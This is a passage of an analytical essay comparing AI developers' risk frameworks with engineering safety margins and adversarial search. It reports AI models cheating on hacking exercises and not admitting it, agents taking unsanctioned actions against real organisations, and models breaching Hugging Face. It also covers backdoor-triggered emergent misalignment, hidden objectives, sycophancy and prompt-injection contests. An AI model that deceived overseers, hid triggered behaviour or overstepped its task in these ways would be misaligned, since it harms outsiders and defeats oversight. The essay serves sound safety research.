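Ten days before the update, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a danger in its 2025 framework because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. Continuing to track it would probably not have helped, because OpenAI had defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with the beliefs they already have. Like the gusset plate failure in Minneapolis, this was a kind of failure that the profession knew about but the designers never analyzed.

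Emergent misalignment is closer to a harm nobody foresaw. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. Some called for AI to enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, so the 20 percent partly reflects the choice of questions.

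The effect did not appear in two control models. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and the effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving it to a user who did not expect it.

In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The trained model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know the phrase would have found the model well behaved, however many ordinary questions they asked.

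Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident while studying something else, and the researchers they surveyed before publication found it very surprising. Nobody could have been expected to list this pathway in 2024. However, the team deliberately trained the model on bad examples, so the experiment shows that such a tendency can arise but doesn't measure how often it arises in ordinary products.

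A listed ability can also cause harm at an unexpected stage. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the models to target the company.

### Do abilities rise together?

The best argument for buffers is that a model's abilities tend to improve together. If so, a company that stays well below a biology threshold will also stay below the dangerous level of many abilities it has never thought to test. Hansson's side relies on a similar spillover in structures.

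A simple statistical model shows how much the argument depends on the correlation between the listed and unlisted abilities. Abilities are measured in standard deviations, a unit of how widely AI models differ, and scores are assumed to follow a bell curve. Both abilities become dangerous at 2 units above average. If an AI model scores x on the listed ability and the correlation is r, its unlisted ability is on average r × x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The table gives the chance that the unlisted ability is already dangerous.

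| Correlation r | No buffer (x = 2) | Buffer of 1 unit (x = 1) | Buffer of 2 units (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32% | 0.6% | 0.0002% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A buffer protects very well against an untested ability when the correlation is 0.9, but not at all when there is no correlation. The first row also assumes that both dangers start at the same level. If the unlisted ability were already dangerous in an average model, the chance of danger would be 50 percent even with the largest buffer in the table, whatever the correlation.

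Studies of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, support a fairly high correlation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single general factor accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in scores among dozens of models. That corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.9 between a test and the factor, since 0.9 squared is roughly 0.8. The research group Epoch AI (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also found one main dimension. But it found a second on which Anthropic's models stood out, because they were relatively strong at long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

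METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported larger differences in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It measured how long people take to do the tasks that models could complete half the time. On many reasoning and coding tests, the best models of the time managed tasks of about an hour or more. When they had to operate a computer through its screen, they managed only tasks of about two minutes, though METR thought poor tools might explain part of that gap. Progress was rapid in most fields, as the general argument predicts, but a model's level in one field was a poor guide to its level in another. OpenAI gave a similar reason for tracking its categories separately in 2023, writing that abilities in different areas need not improve at the same rate.

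These correlations come from abilities that somebody chose to test, and most benchmarks involve knowledge, reasoning or code. No one has measured the correlation for an ability that is missing from the tests. I expect it to be high for something like an unlisted branch of chemistry, which uses the same skills as the listed ones, but I am much less sure that it is high for an ability to form emotional attachments with users.

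Tendencies are a harder case, because retraining can change them quickly without making a model more capable. The update to GPT-4o turned an acceptable model into an unacceptable one in a single release. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on data such as bad medical advice. One of those models had only half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which would put it far below any company's thresholds.

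Google infers from a model's low ability that its risk is acceptable. This is reasonable for a single catastrophic act, because a hostile model that cannot plan an attack will not carry one out. The inference is weaker for harm that builds up over many conversations. Encouraging someone to stop their medicine takes almost no ability, and ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic update.

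### Looking beyond the list

Developers have four main ways to look for dangers they have not listed. One is open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model for unexpected behaviour instead of scoring it on fixed questions. The European code requires developers to include it in their evaluations. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) measured how well this can work in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The result is encouraging for testers with full access, although the teams had the advantage of knowing there was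 something to find.

Open-ended testing is much less likely to catch rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in 1 conversation out of 10,000, testers who hold 1,000 ordinary conversations have a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. They would need to hold about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A product with 10 million conversations a week would produce about 1,000 harmful ones each week.

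System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one of several structured methods that safety engineers use to identify hazards. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and what information comes back to the controller. For each control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon. They then ask how the information behind it could be misleading.

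If analysts had applied the method to the GPT-4o update, they would have examined the loop in which users rate answers and the ratings shape the model. An analyst who asked how a bad answer could get good ratings would probably have thought of flattery, even without a list that included it, though this is easy to say in hindsight. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published safety argument for an AI system and found causes of failure that less structured analysis might miss. It also observed that the leading companies did not describe any such method in detail in their policies. No study has yet counted how many real incidents the method would have prevented.

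OpenAI has since moved some way towards the practices of other industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers should write structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would become safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. The company acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

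Like a weight limit on a bridge or a lower dose of a chemical, staged release limits harm even when nobody knows the cause. If the imaginary chatbot company gives its new version to 1 percent of users, the new version encourages 10 people a week, rather than 1,000, to stop taking their medicine. Someone who read all 100 relevant conversations would soon notice that 10 had gone wrong, when the old version would have produced about 1, but a manager who looked only at the average rating might see an improvement.

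OpenAI had roughly this experience with GPT-4o, because its small trial measured whether people liked the update. Afterwards the company said it would invite some users to test new versions early and would treat problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

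Monitoring can find harms that every earlier step missed, but only after they have begun. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fortune counted 19 published cases by mid-October. These cases show that monitoring finds real problems, but as with the Dutch reports of building mistakes, we can't tell from them what share was missed.

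Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI also did not monitor all the training and other runs in which models used tools. Its new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level of ability, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it checks. OpenAI is also rewriting its main policy. Most of that policy dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

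The new monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, which are sensible checks for a model that writes and runs code. A monitor with that list would not have flagged a chatbot for agreeing too readily with its users. When this happened in April 2025, users were largely the ones who noticed.

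## Does an adversary who searches for weak points make the gap worse?

Wind and corrosion trigger an unanalyzed failure mode only by chance, whereas an opponent looks for one. This is called adversarial search, and the argument is that it can turn a small omission in the analysis into an almost certain failure. Several of the dangers on AI developers' lists involve such an opponent, for example a hacker or a terrorist, although nobody was trying to make ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025.

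### One opening in a hundred

Suppose a system could fail through 100 pathways, and its designers closed 99 of them but never thought of the last. A hazard that strikes one pathway at random has a 1 percent chance of getting through, while an attacker who knows which pathway is open gets through every time.

Most attackers start without that knowledge. If each of k independent attempts has probability q of finding the opening, the probability that at least one succeeds is

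P = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Attempts (k) | Attacker guessing blindly (q = 1%) | Attacker who can rule out 80 closed pathways (q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% | almost 100% |

The same formula applies to storms. If one storm a year hits a random pathway, the chance that at least one gets through in ten years is 9.6 percent. Attackers are more dangerous because they can make many attempts quickly and their skill raises q.

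A partial repair also helps less against an adversary who searches for weak points. Suppose there were two openings and the designers closed one. The chance that a single random strike gets through would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, which halves the risk. The chance that a blind attacker gets through at least once in 500 attempts would fall only from 99.996 percent to 99.3 percent.

Attackers can also respond to defences. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites. They found that an owner facing chance hazards should concentrate the money on the sites where protection has the most effect, while an owner facing an attacker should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

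Suppose two sites could each suffer $10 million of damage, and the owner can afford to prevent $10 million in total. An accident has an 80 percent chance of hitting the first site and a 20 percent chance of hitting the second. Protecting the first site completely leaves an expected loss of $2 million, compared with $5 million if the owner splits the protection evenly. But an attacker would go to the unprotected second site and cause $10 million of damage. An even split would limit this to $5 million, but neither plan would protect a third site that the owner has forgotten.

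In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to appear, on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year would expect to find one bug in a year. A defender who tests 10,000 times as long would find about 10,000, but this is only 1 percent of the total, so the attacker's bug would probably not be among them.

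### When the AI model does the searching

An AI model pursuing a goal its designers gave it can also find routes they did not intend. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested five leading models for cheating on hacking exercises. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a more serious case. Staff ran one hacking exercise 122 times across several models. The models had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

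A human attacker usually chooses a harm and then looks for a way to cause it. Here the task was to solve a puzzle, and the danger to outsiders was a by-product. A developer who listed only hostile people and their aims would have missed this danger. A model also starts with whatever access its users give it, and each ordinary use is another chance for something to go wrong. At a rate of 10 in 122, five runs of that exercise would have had about a 35 percent chance of producing at least one incident. However, developers can read a model's records, retrain it or switch it off, which they cannot do with a criminal.

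### The Murrah Building

On 19 April 1995, a truck bomb destroyed three main columns of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people, most of them inside the building.

In terms of the risk equation used by Beck and colleagues, an attacker chooses when the hazard happens and can make it powerful enough to destroy part of the structure. Designers can still lower the chance that the structure then collapses, though a bomb can destroy more columns than they usually remove when checking a design.

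The Murrah Building is weaker evidence about adversaries who search for weak points. The bomber was attacking the federal agencies inside and did not need to know which columns mattered most. A large bomb in the street in front would have been close to supporting columns wherever it was placed. The hijackers who flew an aircraft into the Pentagon in 2001 evidently did not pick its weakest point either, since joints between its sections helped confine the damage. These attackers caused enormous harm by using great force on targets they had chosen for reasons other than structural weakness.

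After Oklahoma City, the federal government paid much more attention to keeping vehicles away from its buildings. A blast weakens quickly with distance, so a row of bollards helps protect every nearby column, including one whose importance nobody has noticed. This added distance is a safety margin in Hansson's strict sense. Like a weight limit on a bridge, it works even if engineers have not listed every way the structure could fail, although it would not stop an aircraft.

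### What holds attackers back

Natural hazards also expose structures to a great many conditions. Suppose a dangerous combination of wind and traffic occurs on a given bridge once in 100,000 years. Among 10,000 such bridges standing for 50 years, the chance that it will occur on at least one is 99 percent. Engineers have learned of some failure modes from the collapses that resulted. But the chance for any particular bridge is still only 1 in 2,000 over the 50 years. A storm that destroys one bridge does not make the next storm more likely to destroy another, whereas an attacker who finds a weak point can use it again elsewhere until people fix it.

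Unlike a storm, an attacker can be caught before finding a weak point. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of finding one and a 5 percent chance of getting the attacker caught, the search succeeds at most about one time in six, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make.

Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that defenders win when an attack isn't worth the effort, even if the system can still be breached. One way to increase that effort is to make attackers get through several layers. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each of two layers, the chance of passing both in one attempt is 1 in 10,000. A hundred attempts then have about a 1 percent chance of success, down from 63 percent with one layer. However, an attacker who can stay inside the first layer while working on the second needs only about twice as many attempts as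 with one layer. The second layer therefore helps much more if somebody notices that the first has failed, just as a spare hanger helps much more on a bridge that people inspect.

Software is also easier to repair than a bridge. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Calif used an OpenAI model in an audit that OpenAI paid for (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A team at Google found the flaws independently weeks later. On 21 October the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws. Owners could protect their servers by installing an update, whereas the owners of the Silver Bridge's near twin had to close and demolish it.

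Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out. An update also doesn't protect a server if its owner fails to install it.

The two PHP discoveries do not fit Anderson's example very well. If a program had a million equally obscure bugs, two teams would rarely find the same one. Some bugs are evidently much easier to find than others, at least for people using similar tools, and both teams used the same OpenAI model. This makes patching more valuable than in Anderson's example, because defenders are more likely to remove the flaws that attackers would have found. They may still miss some. Calif said that no model could yet uncover "all bugs" with simple prompts, and that its own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

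Defenders are searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the AI tools search exhaustively, work quickly and cost little to run. Yet the agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would help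 attackers exploit known flaws in systems whose owners had not updated them.

This is good evidence that most attackers do not need to invent anything, although the NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody has noticed. A weakness that the security profession knows well can still be missing from an organisation's own analysis. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an attacker in minutes. The thin gusset plates in the Minneapolis bridge were the same kind of omission.

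AI can therefore make such gaps more dangerous by increasing the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the forgotten key, an organisation that faces ten attempts a year has a 1 percent chance of a break-in that year. If AI raises the number to 1,000, the chance is 63 percent, even though the weakness and the method are the same.

A test published a week later further supported the idea that AI can find new routes. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours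 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

These results show that an automated search can find openings that a network's designers missed, at a price that would allow many attempts. However, the conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests on real software and hardware without planted flaws. Success on the hard challenges rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

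The NCSC published its own warning on 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The warning is compatible with its November finding because that finding described what attackers had done, largely with cheap open models and illegally resold access, whereas the institute's test shows what the strongest models can do without safeguards. How long that difference lasts will depend on who gets access to the strongest models.

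### New routes to harms already on the list

In red teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public red-teaming contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts (about 1 in 29) succeeded, and all 22 models failed repeatedly.

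*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Contestants hid instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email, and tried to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user. Between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need eight for an even chance of succeeding at least once against the most vulnerable model, and 139 against the least vulnerable.

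The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as the formula predicts if q stays constant. For the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, the average success rate of 0.5 percent is misleading. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 320 for each of 37 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about seven scenarios should have survived every attempt, but 24 did. Contestants spread their attempts unevenly, which explains some of the difference, but some pathways also seem to have been much harder to open than others. If so, persistence would help an attacker less than the formula suggests.

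The attackers' skill also mattered. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and in four of them all the attacks came from a single contestant. One family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The models therefore share some weaknesses, like hangers from one bad batch, and switching to another company's model may not provide much independent protection. Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The success rates are an upper bound for attacks of this kind and don't predict how often such attacks will happen.

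Developers can use such results to lower q. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would fall from 99.5 percent to 59 percent. That risk is still large, which is one reason to monitor users across conversations as well as check each request.

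The organisers of these contests decided in advance what would count as harm. Contestants could find new ways to cause it, but they had no reason to report a harm the rules left out. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop organised by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Participants thought red teaming was useful for assessing known risks but limited for finding unknown or chronic ones. This was expert opinion, not a measurement, and it came before both contests, but it describes the contests' main limitation well.

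### What would settle the question

Investigators could check whether the pathway used in each attack was listed in the risk assessment made beforehand, and do the same for accidents. If attacks used unlisted pathways much more often than accidents did, that would strongly support the argument that adversaries make the gap worse. Similar rates would count against it.

The comparison would need a fair number of cases, because with 50 incidents in each group, shares of 60 and 40 percent would be barely distinguishable from chance. It would also have to include failed attacks. Defenders protect the pathways on their list best, so successful attacks would tend to come through unlisted ones even if attackers tried every pathway equally often.

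Investigators would have to agree on how specific the listed pathways should be before they looked at the incidents. For example, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models used a listed pathway if the entry is "cyberattack", but perhaps not if the entry must be "cyberattack by a model under evaluation".

Comparing independent searches would help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws in a program and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The second team found three-quarters of the flaws that the first team found, so its 30 are probably about three-quarters of the total. That puts the total at about 40, of which the teams have found 35. If they had only one flaw in common, the same method would put the total at about 600. The teams should use different tools, because two teams relying on the same AI model may miss the same flaws, making the estimate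 too low. The most useful comparison would be between the flaws defenders find and those attackers later use.
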